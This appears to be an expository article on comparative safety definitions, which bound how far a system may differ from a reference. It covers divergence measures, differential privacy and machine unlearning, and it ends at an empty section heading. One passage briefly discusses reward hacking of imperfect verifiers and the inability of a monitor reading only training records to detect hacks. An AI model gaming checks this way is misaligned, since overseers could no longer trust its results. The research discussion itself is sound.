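# Defining AI safety properties by comparison with a reference system

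## What it means to define safety by comparison

A safety property is a condition that engineers place on a system's behaviour to prevent some harm. Many safety properties are absolute, meaning that they forbid a kind of behaviour or cap how often it may occur. A comparative safety property instead limits how much a system may differ from a real or hypothetical reference system. Such definitions appear in research on privacy, deleting data from trained models, copyright, fine-tuning language models and autonomous agents. A looser version appears in policy debates about what risk a new AI model adds to the risk that exists without it.

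A language model is a program that produces text by drawing from a probability distribution over possible continuations. An absolute rule might forbid it from ever outputting a particular private person's home address. A comparative rule would require it to be no more likely to output the address than a reference model whose training data did not contain it. A model can break the absolute rule while satisfying the comparative one. For example, a model that invents addresses will occasionally produce the real one by chance. The reference model may also produce the address if both models trained on a neighbour's posts and a photograph of the street from which anyone could work it out. The comparative rule then allows the deployed model to do the same.

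### The four parts

Every comparative definition has four parts: the system under test, the reference system (also called the baseline), a measure of the difference between them, and a budget, the amount of difference the definition allows. In the address example, the system is the deployed model, the reference is the same model trained without the address, the measure is the ratio between two probabilities, and the budget is a ratio of one. Most definitions allow a somewhat larger budget, because a system that must match its reference exactly can't improve on it.

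*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) defines copyright protection by comparing a model with a "safe" model that had no access to the protected work. For every prompt and every protected work, the model's output distribution must diverge from the safe model's by at most k bits. The user of the definition chooses the safe model and the measure of divergence, and the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on these choices.

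People choose a reference either because it is what would happen by default (a descriptive baseline) or because it is what ought to happen (a normative baseline). The model without the address is a descriptive baseline. *SteinGate* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward), uses a normative one. It compares the distribution of the agent's costs with a designated safe distribution, which specifies what costs are acceptable. The comparison makes sense even if no existing agent produces the safe distribution.

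Defining safety by comparison is attractive mainly because it doesn't require a list of harms. An absolute rule must specify what it forbids, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong when a capable system pursues an imperfectly specified goal. A limit on how much the system may differ from a reference applies to all events, including those nobody thought of. Engineers can also often build such a limit into the system. Differential privacy adds noise to an analysis so that one person's data hardly changes the result; a quantilizer picks at random among the better-scoring actions that a trusted source might take; and the usual objective for fine-tuning language models subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before fine-tuning.

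### Two premises

A comparison by itself shows only that two systems are alike. To conclude that a system is safe, we also need to know that it is close enough to the reference and that the bad event is rare under the reference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* for agents that stay near a "base policy". A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the base policy is the reference. They argue that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy remain very unlikely under the agent's policy.

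Without the second premise, the argument establishes little. If the reference discloses the address in one conversation out of five, a system that is at most twice as likely to do so may disclose it in two out of five and still satisfy the definition. Vyas and colleagues describe a case where the reference produces the unwanted output almost every time, because the prompt contains the protected text and an instruction to print it. A model that never had access to the work will comply, so the definition permits any other model to comply too. They consider this correct for copyright, since a word processor does not infringe when someone pastes a poem into it. If the text is a working exploit or a recipe for a poison, it is less reassuring that a model that never had access to it would also repeat it.

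Definitions usually enforce the first premise, that the system stays close to the reference, and assume the second, that disasters are rare under the reference. Designers can prove things about closeness because it is a relation between two probability distributions, whereas the rarity of disasters under the reference is a fact about the world. Enforcing the first premise does not establish the second. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies models that learn from an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for computer code, when the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, which the paper calls hacks. It notes that keeping the trained model close to its starting point yields a small probability of hacks only when both the permitted distance and the starting model's own hack probability are small. It also proves that the complete record of training has the same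 probability distribution whether the accepted answers are all correct or include hacks. A monitor that reads only that record therefore cannot tell which is the case, for the reference or for the trained model, so someone has to audit answers from outside.

Defending the second premise also still requires part of the list of bad events that the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary, because one can't argue that an event is rare under the reference without having some event, or class of events, in mind. Cohen and colleagues explicitly assume only that their trusted policy avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that it is trustworthy in every sense. One can instead try to argue from a long record in which the reference caused no disaster of any kind, but such a record supports the claim only for circumstances like those in the record and disasters frequent enough that they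 would have appeared in it.

### Three measures of difference

The strength of the second premise depends on which of three common measures is used. P denotes the probabilities that the system gives to events, and Q denotes those that the reference gives to the same events.

A *ratio bound* of c means that P(A) is at most c times Q(A) for every event A. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, note that empirical scientists call this ratio relative risk. Some authors state the bound as a logarithm, so a bound of k bits means a ratio of at most 2^k.

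*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is an average. For each thing the system might do, take the logarithm of how much likelier the system makes it than the reference does, and average these logarithms using the system's own probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The order of P and Q matters. In this order, the measure gives heavy weight to things the system does often but the reference rarely does.

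*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to the same event. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, warn that two conventions are in use. Theirs gives values twice as large as the definition here, so the meaning of a budget of 0.01 depends on the convention.

Suppose a disaster has probability one in a million under the reference. If the system's probability can be at most 100 times the reference's, the disaster has probability at most 1 in 10,000 under the system. A limit of 0.01 on the total variation distance instead allows a probability of up to 0.01 plus one in a million, slightly more than 1%.

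KL divergence takes a short calculation. Sort everything the system might do into two bins, disaster and no disaster. Lumping outcomes together can never increase the divergence, a fact known as the data processing inequality, which van Erven and Harremoës prove for a whole family of such measures. So if the full divergence is within the budget k, the divergence between the two-bin versions is too. With p for the probability of disaster under the system and q for its probability under the reference, this gives

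p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ k

If q is one in a million and k is ln 100 (4.6 nats, which looks like the counterpart of a ratio of 100), the largest p that satisfies the inequality is about 0.38. That probability is about 380,000 times the base rate, and the logarithm of this ratio is 12.85, which contributes 4.9 nats when weighted by 0.38. The harmless outcomes, now somewhat less likely, contribute about −0.3, for a total of 4.6. With a budget of 10 nats, the same calculation gives a p of about 0.76. These limits are exact, because a system can reach them by keeping the reference's proportions within each bin and shifting probability from one bin to the other.

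| Measure | Budget | Highest permitted probability of a one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio bound | 100 | 0.01% |
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | just over 1% |
| KL divergence | ln 100 (4.6 nats) | about 38% |
| KL divergence | 10 nats | about 76% |

If the reference has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, a system certain to cause it must have a KL divergence from the reference of at least 13.8 nats, the negative natural logarithm of one in a million. A limit of 0.1 nats still permits a disaster probability of about 1.2%. Reducing that to the 1 in 10,000 that the ratio bound gave would require a limit of about 0.00036 nats, and the system could then hardly do anything that the reference does not.

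KL divergence is looser because it averages over outcomes, so a system can offset one enormous increase in probability against many outcomes that barely changed. A ratio bound must hold for each event separately, so a large increase in any one of them breaks it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) makes this point about fine-tuning, where the KL penalty need not grow in proportion to a shift towards rare extreme events, and proposes limits on Rényi divergences instead. Rényi divergences are a family of measures with a parameter called the order. KL divergence has order 1, and the logarithm of the ratio bound has order infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence never falls as the order rises, so a ratio bound of c always implies a KL divergence of at most ln c. The reverse fails, as the table shows.

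Vyas and colleagues partly solved this problem by proving that a KL budget behaves almost like a ratio bound if the logarithm of the ratio stays near its average for nearly all of the system's outputs. The small probability that it strays is added to the bound, and this term does not shrink however rare the disaster is under the reference.

The measures also differ in how much a safer reference lowers the permitted probability of disaster. Suppose engineers replace the reference with one under which the disaster has probability one in a trillion, a million times lower than before. Under the ratio bound, the permitted probability also falls by a factor of a million. Under a KL budget of 10 nats, it falls from 76% to about 39%, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the base rate. Under total variation, it stays at 1%. The second premise therefore adds almost nothing to a guarantee based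 on total variation, and much less than one might expect to a guarantee based on KL.

KL divergence shares one guarantee with the ratio bound. If a system's divergence from the reference is finite, any event that is impossible under the reference is also impossible for the system. Total variation does not guarantee this, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the defect is serious when an agent maximizes an imperfect score. If a total variation limit is the agent's only constraint, the agent uses all the deviation allowed, and the only actions it takes more often than the reference does are ones that maximize the score, which is the behaviour the limit was meant to restrain. This happens even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

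### Repeated use

All of these figures are for one comparison. Systems act many times, so a per-step budget may mean something quite different over a whole run.

If a ratio bound of c holds at each of T steps, a whole sequence of actions can still be up to c^T times as likely as under the reference. For example, suppose a disaster requires three particular commands in a row, and the reference issues each with probability 1 in 100 when its turn comes. Under the reference, the disaster has probability one in a million. A system with a ratio bound of 100 at each step could issue every command with certainty, and so cause the disaster every time, without violating the bound at any step.

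The risk is easier to bound when a single step can cause the disaster. If the reference's probability of causing it is at most q at each step, and the system's is at most c times the reference's, then the system's probability of causing it over T steps is at most T × c × q. If q is one in a million and c is 100, this bound is 10% after a thousand steps and 100% after ten thousand, when it no longer rules anything out. The bound holds only if the reference's probability is at most q in every situation the system can bring about, not just in those the reference usually encounters. For example, a driver who is safe on ordinary roads may not be safe after someone else has steered the car onto a railway track.

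Cohen and colleagues note that a language model's KL divergence over its whole lifetime equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step, and they advise engineers to think in terms of the total. Even 0.01 nats per token (the word or word fragment a model produces at each step) comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens, which in the example above was enough for a 76% chance of disaster. Total variation over many steps is also at most the sum of the per-step values, so a limit of 0.01 per step no longer constrains anything after a hundred steps.

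### A property of pairs

A single output can prove that a system broke an absolute rule, such as one that forbids printing an address. But the same output cannot prove that the system broke a comparative rule, because that depends on how likely the output was from the system and how likely it would have been from the reference, and a transcript shows neither probability. Even an output that looks impossible without the private data is evidence of a violation only to someone who knows what the reference would have done.

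In computer security, *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference to express the requirement that secret activity on a shared machine does not leak to ordinary users. The condition holds if, for any sequence of commands, the other users see the same output when the secret group's commands are deleted and the machine is run again. The reference is the same machine run on the shortened sequence, and the budget is zero. Later definitions relaxed the budget. Tschantz and colleagues observe that differential privacy with a budget of zero is identical to noninterference.

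Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave the general account in *Hyperproperties*. They describe a system by its set of traces, each of which records one complete run. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a property of traces, because one can judge each run on its own. Noninterference is instead a condition on the whole set of traces, which they call a hyperproperty, because whether a run is acceptable depends on whether the system can also produce the run without the secret commands. Two finite runs can refute some hyperproperties, for example two runs that at first look the same to an ordinary user and then show that user different things. They treat a condition on several systems as a condition on one combined system, where each run consists of one run from each of the original systems.

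Removing some of a system's behaviours can make it violate a comparative property, though it can't make it violate an absolute prohibition, since doing less can't add a forbidden act. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. If the first two options are removed, the program always outputs the secret. Similarly, a filter that only removes behaviours from an AI system could move it further from its reference.

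Nearly all modern conditions concern probabilities, and a pair of runs is not enough to test these either. The tester has to estimate frequencies. Concluding with 95% confidence that a disaster has a probability below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent runs with no disaster. Showing at the same confidence that the reference's own rate is below one in a million takes about three million. These figures are for one event named in advance, whereas a ratio bound applies to all events. Testing can therefore expose a bad violation, but a strong comparative guarantee nearly always requires a proof about how the system was built.

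### What to ask about a reference

Definitions of this kind differ in whether the reference exists. Some references are programs that anyone with access can run, such as a language model before fine-tuning. Others could be built, but building them costs money. For example, a company could retrain a large model without one file, but it will rarely want to pay for that. Others are purely hypothetical, such as how the world would have gone if an agent had done nothing. Someone has to model these hypothetical references, and the model will have errors of its own.

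It also matters who claims that the reference is safe, and on what evidence. The evidence may be a proof, a track record, a legal rule that declares certain conduct acceptable, or simply the judgement of the company that builds the system. Some definitions include no claim that the reference is safe. Differential privacy, for example, uses as its reference an analysis that omits one person's data, and that analysis may still reach a conclusion that harms that person.

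Finally, checking the comparison requires access to both models. A developer who has both can compute the exact probability that each gives to a piece of text. An outsider who can only send prompts to the deployed model has to rely on what the developer reports about the reference model.

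## Differential privacy: the analysis run without one person's data

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the result of an analysis. The US census uses it, and Apple has said that macOS does too. Researchers developed it after finding that they could not achieve a more ambitious goal.

### Why the original goal failed

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't learn without access. His proposal already defines privacy by comparison. The reference is an observer who has not seen the statistics, and the budget for learning more than that observer is zero. According to Tschantz and colleagues, Dalenius doubted that statisticians could meet this goal in practice because it would restrict too severely what they could publish.

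Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet it if observers may have outside information. In their example, a person's exact height is private, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An observer knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little by itself, but if the database gives the Lithuanian average as 5 feet 6 inches, the observer learns that Gross is 5 feet 4.

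The general proof constructs such a hint for nearly any useful database and any secret:

1. Write what an analyst learns from the database as a string of bits, w. If the database is useful, nobody can reliably guess w beforehand. Dwork and Naor measure this by min-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the likeliest value. If the likeliest value has probability 1 in 1,024, the min-entropy is 10 bits.
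2. Write the secret as another string of bits, y. The proof requires w to have a min-entropy of somewhat more than three times the length of y, so that w remains hard to guess even for someone who knows the secret.
3. Condense w into a string r that is as long as y and looks like a series of coin flips. A function known as a randomness extractor does this with the help of a random seed, which can be public.
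4. Compare y and r bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If y is 1011 and r is 0110, the result is 1101. The hint consists of this result and the seed.

The hint alone reveals almost nothing about the secret, because r is nearly random and 1101 is about equally likely whatever the secret is. Someone who also has access to the database knows w, so they can compute r = 0110 from w and the seed, then compare it with 1101 to recover the secret, 1011.

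Adding noise to the database's answers doesn't prevent this. Dwork and Naor replace the extractor with a "fuzzy" one, which recovers the same r from any string close enough to the original. They concede that their adversary is arguably contrived, but the proof shows that the obstacle is the usefulness of the answers. An encrypted message can inform its recipient without revealing anything to an eavesdropper, because only the recipient has the key. With a database, the analyst may also be the adversary.

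The observer could have learned Terry Gross's height even if she had not been in the database, so deleting her record would not have protected her. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) therefore replaced absolute guarantees about disclosure with relative ones. *Differential Privacy for Statistics* (Dwork and Smith, 2009) describes the change as a move from comparing an adversary's view of a person before and after the release to comparing the person's risk with and without their data in the database. The new reference is the same analysis, published to the same observers with the same hints, but run without one person's row.

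### The definition

Let M be an algorithm that takes a database and makes some random choices in producing its output. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ by one person's row, and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The probabilities come only from M's random choices. If δ is zero, the condition limits the ratio of the two probabilities to at most e^ε. This limit holds in both directions because either database may have the extra row. Researchers have applied the same inequality to deleting data from trained models and to copyright.

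Suppose an insurer consults the published results of a study and would refuse an applicant with probability 5% if she did not take part in the study. At an ε of 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so if she takes part, the probability is between about 4.5% and 5.5%. At an ε of 1 the upper limit is 13.6%, and at an ε of 2 it is 37%. Dwork and Smith call the choice of ε a social question. They tend to think of values such as 0.01 or 0.1, or in some cases ln 2 or ln 3, for which e^ε is 2 or 3.

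The δ term works like a limit on total variation distance and has the same weakness. Suppose an agency picks one person at random from a million and publishes their complete record. Adding or removing any one row changes the probability of any output by about one in a million, so the agency satisfies the definition with an ε of zero and a δ of about one in a million, even though it always exposes someone's complete record. Dwork and Smith raise this objection to additive guarantees, and the usual remedy is to make δ far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

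Adding noise is the simplest way to satisfy the definition. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, show why exact counts are unsafe even when they cover many people. If an analyst asks how many people in a medical database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people other than Mr. X have it, the difference between the answers reveals whether Mr. X has the trait.

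The Laplace mechanism adds random noise to each count, drawn from a distribution that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. When the true count is f, the probability density of the answer r is proportional to exp(−ε·|r − f|). Moving f by 1 changes the exponent by at most ε, so no answer becomes more than e^ε times as likely. At an ε of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. The noise in the difference between the analyst's two counts has a standard deviation of 20, which hides whether Mr. X contributed 1 to it. Answering both questions uses a total privacy budget of 0.2. The noise does not depend on the size of the database, so an error of 14 that would ruin a count of 30 hardly matters in a count of 30,000.

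### The smoker's premium

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, uses the example of a smoker called Mary to show what the definition leaves out. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They rise whether or not her data are in the study, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without her. Mary may also benefit if the finding persuades her to stop smoking. Dwork and Roth accept that others know more about the smoker after the study than before, but by their definition the study did not leak the smoker's information.

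In their slides, Nissim and Wood (2017) call the analysis without a person's information that person's "ideal world". Despite the normative name, this baseline is descriptive. It is ideal only in that nobody used the person's data, and Mary's premium still goes up in her ideal world.

Differential privacy shows only that Mary's taking part made little difference to the probability of whatever happens to her. It can't show that publishing a result is safe, because it doesn't assume that bad events are rare under the reference. Preventing harms that would have happened without her data requires other safeguards.

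One defence of this is that Dwork and Naor's proof rules out any stronger promise. Another is that preventing the harm would mean suppressing the finding. The computer scientist Frank McSherry, whose argument Tschantz and colleagues summarize, distinguishes secrets "from you", which you hand over, from secrets "about you", which others may infer without your help. He questions whether keeping secrets "about you" counts as privacy, since preventing such inferences would also prevent scientific progress.

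However, the definition gives every participant the same assurance, even though the finding depends on enough of them taking part. In a thousand-person study, removing one person's row changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^0.1, but removing all thousand rows can change it by a factor of up to e^100. Dwork and Naor intend the protection to weaken as groups grow, because a statistical database is meant to reveal facts about large groups.

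Some such facts are dangerous to the people they describe. Tschantz and colleagues consider a neural network that predicts a person's sexual orientation from a photograph. If its developers had trained it with differential privacy, each participant could know that their own data hardly affected the network, but anyone with a photograph of them could still use it to predict their orientation. A person who foresaw this would gain little by declining to take part, and would have to persuade others to decline as well to prevent it.

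Leaving out these harms makes sense when a person is deciding whether to contribute data, which is the decision the definition was designed for. The omission is a serious gap when someone is deciding whether to run the study or release the model, a question that neither Mary's consent nor a small ε can settle.

### Records that depend on each other

Removing a person's row from a dataset doesn't always remove their effect on the rest of the data. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), argued that a privacy definition should require hiding the evidence that someone took part in the process that generated the data. In their example, retold by Tschantz and colleagues, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become linked. Deleting Bob's account and his own links leaves the link between Alice and Charlie, which would not exist if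 he had never joined.

The reference could be the database with Bob's row deleted or the database that would exist if Bob had never joined. Differential privacy uses the first, which anyone holding the data can produce. Using the second requires a model of how people make friends. Kifer and Machanavajjhala concluded that one row can contain all the evidence of a person's participation only if the rows are independent. Several later papers went further and stated that differential privacy assumes independence.

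Tschantz and colleagues reply that it doesn't, if one reads the guarantee as a claim about causes. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Replacing Ada's record with a false one would leave Byron's record unchanged, so the effect on the output would be within ε, however closely the two records are related. But if Ada's genes had been different, Byron's might have been too. Her genes can affect the output through both records, so their effect can be as large as 2ε.

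A limit on what an observer can infer about Ada from the output does need an extra assumption, such as independent records or an observer who already knows every record but hers. This is because Byron's record is informative about her even if nobody intervenes on anything. Without such an assumption, the limit would again conflict with Dwork and Naor's proof. Tschantz and colleagues point out that, even without these assumptions, the definition limits how much the observer's beliefs would differ between having Ada's record in the database and leaving it out.

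The causal reading resolves the mathematical dispute but confirms the critics' practical point. For Ada, the reference is a survey that still includes her son. If ten relatives share a gene variant and all take part, removing one of them still leaves nine records that reveal it. Changing all ten records at an ε of 0.1 can multiply a probability by e, or about 2.7, which would raise a 5% risk to 13.6%. A curator can protect the family by treating it as a single row, but the noise then has to be ten times larger for the same ε.

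### What counts as one row

The text used to train a language model isn't organized as a table with one row per person, so developers have to decide whether the reference leaves out a sequence of tokens, a document or everything one person wrote. The same ε gives a different privacy guarantee for each choice.

*VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, on the same 13 trillion tokens as the largest Gemma 2 model. Each training step computes the change that each example would make to the model, scales down any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The paper states a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the reference is the same training run with one such sequence blanked out.

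A long document can fill many sequences, and one sequence can contain several short documents. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. For a text that fits in one sequence and appears seven times, the general rule for groups gives an ε of 14, a ratio of about 1.2 million. A direct analysis of the training might give a lower figure. But a ratio of 7.4 for one sequence is not evidence that the ratio is similar for someone whose name and address appear on hundreds of pages.

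Thirteen trillion tokens make roughly 13 billion sequences, so VaultGemma's δ is about one divided by the number of sequences. By itself, a δ of that size would permit a procedure that published one whole sequence picked at random. VaultGemma's training adds Gaussian noise and does not publish sequences this way, but one has to know the method to tell, because ε and δ do not rule out such a procedure.

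In practice the protection appears to work for single sequences. The team took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some.

Training with differential privacy makes a model less accurate. The team says VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares how much of what the two models write is factually correct. VaultGemma averaged 39.5% on science topics, against 50.4% for Gemma 3, and 43.2% on AI topics, against 51.9%. Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe,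 so privacy may not account for the whole gap. But some loss of accuracy is likely, because a training method that hides anything found in only one sequence hides obscure facts along with private ones.

### Public data inside the reference

Developers can avoid most of this loss of accuracy by applying differential privacy only to the last stage of training. They start from a model trained without privacy protection on text or images from the web, then fine-tune it privately on sensitive data. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) reports results on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in pictures. Private training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at an ε of 8, while starting from a model trained on four billion web images raised accuracy to 86.8% at an ε of 1.

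The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2, an early public language model, on its users' messages with an ε of 0.1. A user called Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully say that it kept its promise. The reference is GPT-2 fine-tuned without Peter's messages, and that model would complete the sentence too, because Peter once put his number in a report to the government that ended up on the web. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 does reproduce his number.

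Moving more data into the reference shrinks the privacy budget without protecting anyone better. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures from the internet, scores 96.2% on a standard set of small images called CIFAR-10 without any training on that set. It therefore satisfies differential privacy with respect to CIFAR-10 with both ε and δ at zero, but this guarantee does not cover the people in the 400 million pictures.

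The defence of the smoking study doesn't apply here. Mary's premium rises in her reference because of a fact about smokers in general, which the study would have found without her. Peter's number is in his reference because a model memorized his own record, and the company chose to start from that model. Tramèr and colleagues respond to the objection that the leak happened when Peter published the number. They argue that a model can spread information far beyond the setting in which someone shared it, and that people often don't know what is online about them. GPT-2's training data, for example, included the transcript of a private group chat whose participants probably didn't know that anyone had recorded it. Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on curated sources or on data whose owners have consented, although it's unclear how much this would reduce accuracy.

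### Estimating ε from outside

A stated ε comes from a mathematical proof, and a programming mistake can invalidate it. Auditors can check it by running the system many times with a particular record and many times without it, and trying to tell from each output whether the record was there. Let t be the fraction of runs with the record in which the auditor correctly answers yes, and f the fraction of runs without it in which the auditor wrongly answers yes. The definition requires t to be at most e^ε · f + δ, so

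ε ≥ ln( (t − δ) / f )

If t is 30%, f is 10% and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1. With a thousand runs of each kind, the auditor can defend a lower bound of only about 0.8 after allowing for sampling error. A developer's claim that ε is 0.5 would therefore be false, but a claim that it is 2 would remain unconfirmed, because a better test might have told the runs apart more often.

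Tschantz and colleagues note that this is the same problem as measuring the size of an effect in a randomized experiment, and that researchers have used significance tests and confidence intervals to find violations of differential privacy. Another group studied the compiled code and configuration files of Apple's operating system to work out the privacy budget, ε, that it used. That approach fails when the system runs on someone else's server, which leaves experiments as the main option.

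The number of runs limits what an audit can show. Even if the auditor is right every time, a thousand runs without the record can establish only that the false alarm rate is below about 0.3%, so the highest lower bound the audit can put on ε is 5.8. A thousand complete training runs are infeasible for a large language model. The memorization test on VaultGemma needed only the finished model, but it doesn't estimate ε, since a model could pass it and still reveal in subtler ways that a sequence was in its training data. An audit also tests only the unit that the auditor adds or removes. If that unit is one sequence, the audit doesn't measure how much the model depends on a person who appears in a thousand sequences.

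## Exact unlearning: the model retrained without the deleted data

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Lawyers still debate whether this right extends to models trained on the data. A company can easily erase a row from a database, but if it has already trained a model on that row, the row's effect is spread across the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can pick out the ones that hold it. The field of machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen data from trained models. Its reference is the retrained model, which the same training procedure would have produced without those data.

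Differential privacy guarantees in advance that each person's data will have only a small effect on the model. Exact unlearning removes that effect entirely, but only for people who ask for deletion. Differential privacy with an ε of zero would prevent a model from learning anything, but exact unlearning doesn't, because the model can still learn from everyone else.

### Why the definition compares distributions

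Let A be a training algorithm, U a deletion procedure, D′ a dataset that contains Ann's record and D the same dataset without it. The definition that Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) amounts to requiring, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[ U(A(D′), D′, Ann's record) ∈ S ] = Pr[ A(D) ∈ S ]

The two sides are probabilities because training is random. Training starts from random parameters and processes the data in small random batches, and parallel computations finish in an unpredictable order. As a result, training twice on the same data usually produces two different models.

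Suppose training without Ann's record produces model X half the time and model Y half the time, while training with it produces X nine times out of ten. An exact deletion procedure must produce each model half the time. If the company then shows Ann model Y, she has learned little, because training with her record can also produce Y. Retraining once and comparing the results wouldn't help her either, since two retraining runs without her record would produce different models half the time.

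### Sharded training

The simplest exact procedure is to discard the model and train a new one on the remaining data. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation this requires with a method called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. A company using SISA splits its data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each shard alone. Within each shard, it adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the model's parameters before each new slice. The models answer queries by majority vote. To delete a record, the company retrains only the model for that record's shard, starting from the copy saved before it added the slice containing that record.

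The Purchase dataset has 250,000 shopping records. If it is split into 20 shards, deleting one record means retraining on 12,499 records instead of 249,999, or about a twentieth as many. Dividing each shard into 50 slices reduces the average amount of retraining by about another third, to the equivalent of 8,400 records.

The savings shrink when the company handles many requests together, because they fall in different shards. For N records, S shards and K requests in one batch, the expected number of records to retrain on, without slicing, is

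N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

Handling 8 requests means retraining on about 84,000 records, or a third of the data. Handling 60 means retraining on about 238,000, which saves little computation over starting again. With slicing included, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a 4.6-fold speed-up for 8 requests, with a loss of less than two percentage points of accuracy.

Accuracy falls more on harder tasks, because each model sees too few examples of each category. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 picture categories, the speed-up for 39 deletion requests was only 1.36 times. The share of pictures whose correct label was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on public images recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the deletion guarantee doesn't cover the people in those images. Tramèr and colleagues criticized private fine-tuning for the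 same gap.

SISA also changes the reference. After a deletion, the company has what SISA would have produced without the record, a committee of 20 weaker models instead of the single model it might otherwise have trained. The definition permits this because it only requires the unlearned model and the reference to use the same training method. But the company has to choose that method before training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can apply such methods afterwards to an existing model like Meta's Llama 3.

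### Requests that depend on the model

SISA's guarantee rests on the unstated assumption that people decide whether to request deletion without looking at the model. Suppose a company splits its records between two shards, and an activist works out from the published model who is in the first one and persuades all of them to request deletion. Everyone who remains is then in the second shard. Retraining from scratch would have divided the remaining people at random, and if there are a hundred of them, the chance of all landing in one shard is far below one in a billion billion. The company followed its procedure correctly, but the result no longer has the distribution that the definition requires.

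*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that SISA is exact when requests don't depend on the published models, and gives a fix for when they do. In the fix, the company draws each shard independently, so a record may be in several shards or in none, and uses differential privacy to limit what the published output reveals about the draw. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) formally defines a requester who responds to published models as a function that takes up to p earlier published models and returns a request to change r records.

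Many people will ask for deletion only after they see the model reveal something about them. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) contrasts two users. Alice's data are in a model that the company runs as a service and updates after every request. If other people's deletions change how the model treats her data, she can respond with a request of her own. Bob's data are in a model whose parameters the company will publish. The company collects requests for a while, processes them together and releases a model that reproduces Bob's personal information, and by then it is too late for him to do anything. Bob's requests satisfy the condition that makes the mathematics simple, but only because he never had the chance to react to the model.

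### Approximate unlearning

Even with shards, exact deletion takes too much computation for most large models, so many methods adjust the trained model directly. Some of these methods are proven to satisfy (ε, δ)-certified unlearning, a definition that uses the inequality from differential privacy. The inequality must hold in both directions between the adjusted model and a model made from the remaining data alone, for every set of deleted records.

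The certified definition covers the deletion of any number of records with a single ε, whereas differential privacy's guarantee weakens for larger groups of records. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a version in which the reference can be the output of any algorithm that sees only the remaining data, not just the original training algorithm. This is enough to protect the people whose data was deleted, but it doesn't ensure that the new model is as good as a retrained one.

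Some researchers compare only what the two models output. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) call this weak unlearning in a survey also titled *Machine Unlearning*, and note that it doesn't show whether the internal parameters have lost the data. Other methods have no proof. One continues training on the remaining data, hoping the model will forget the deleted data. Another, gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse on the deleted records.

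### The same model from different data

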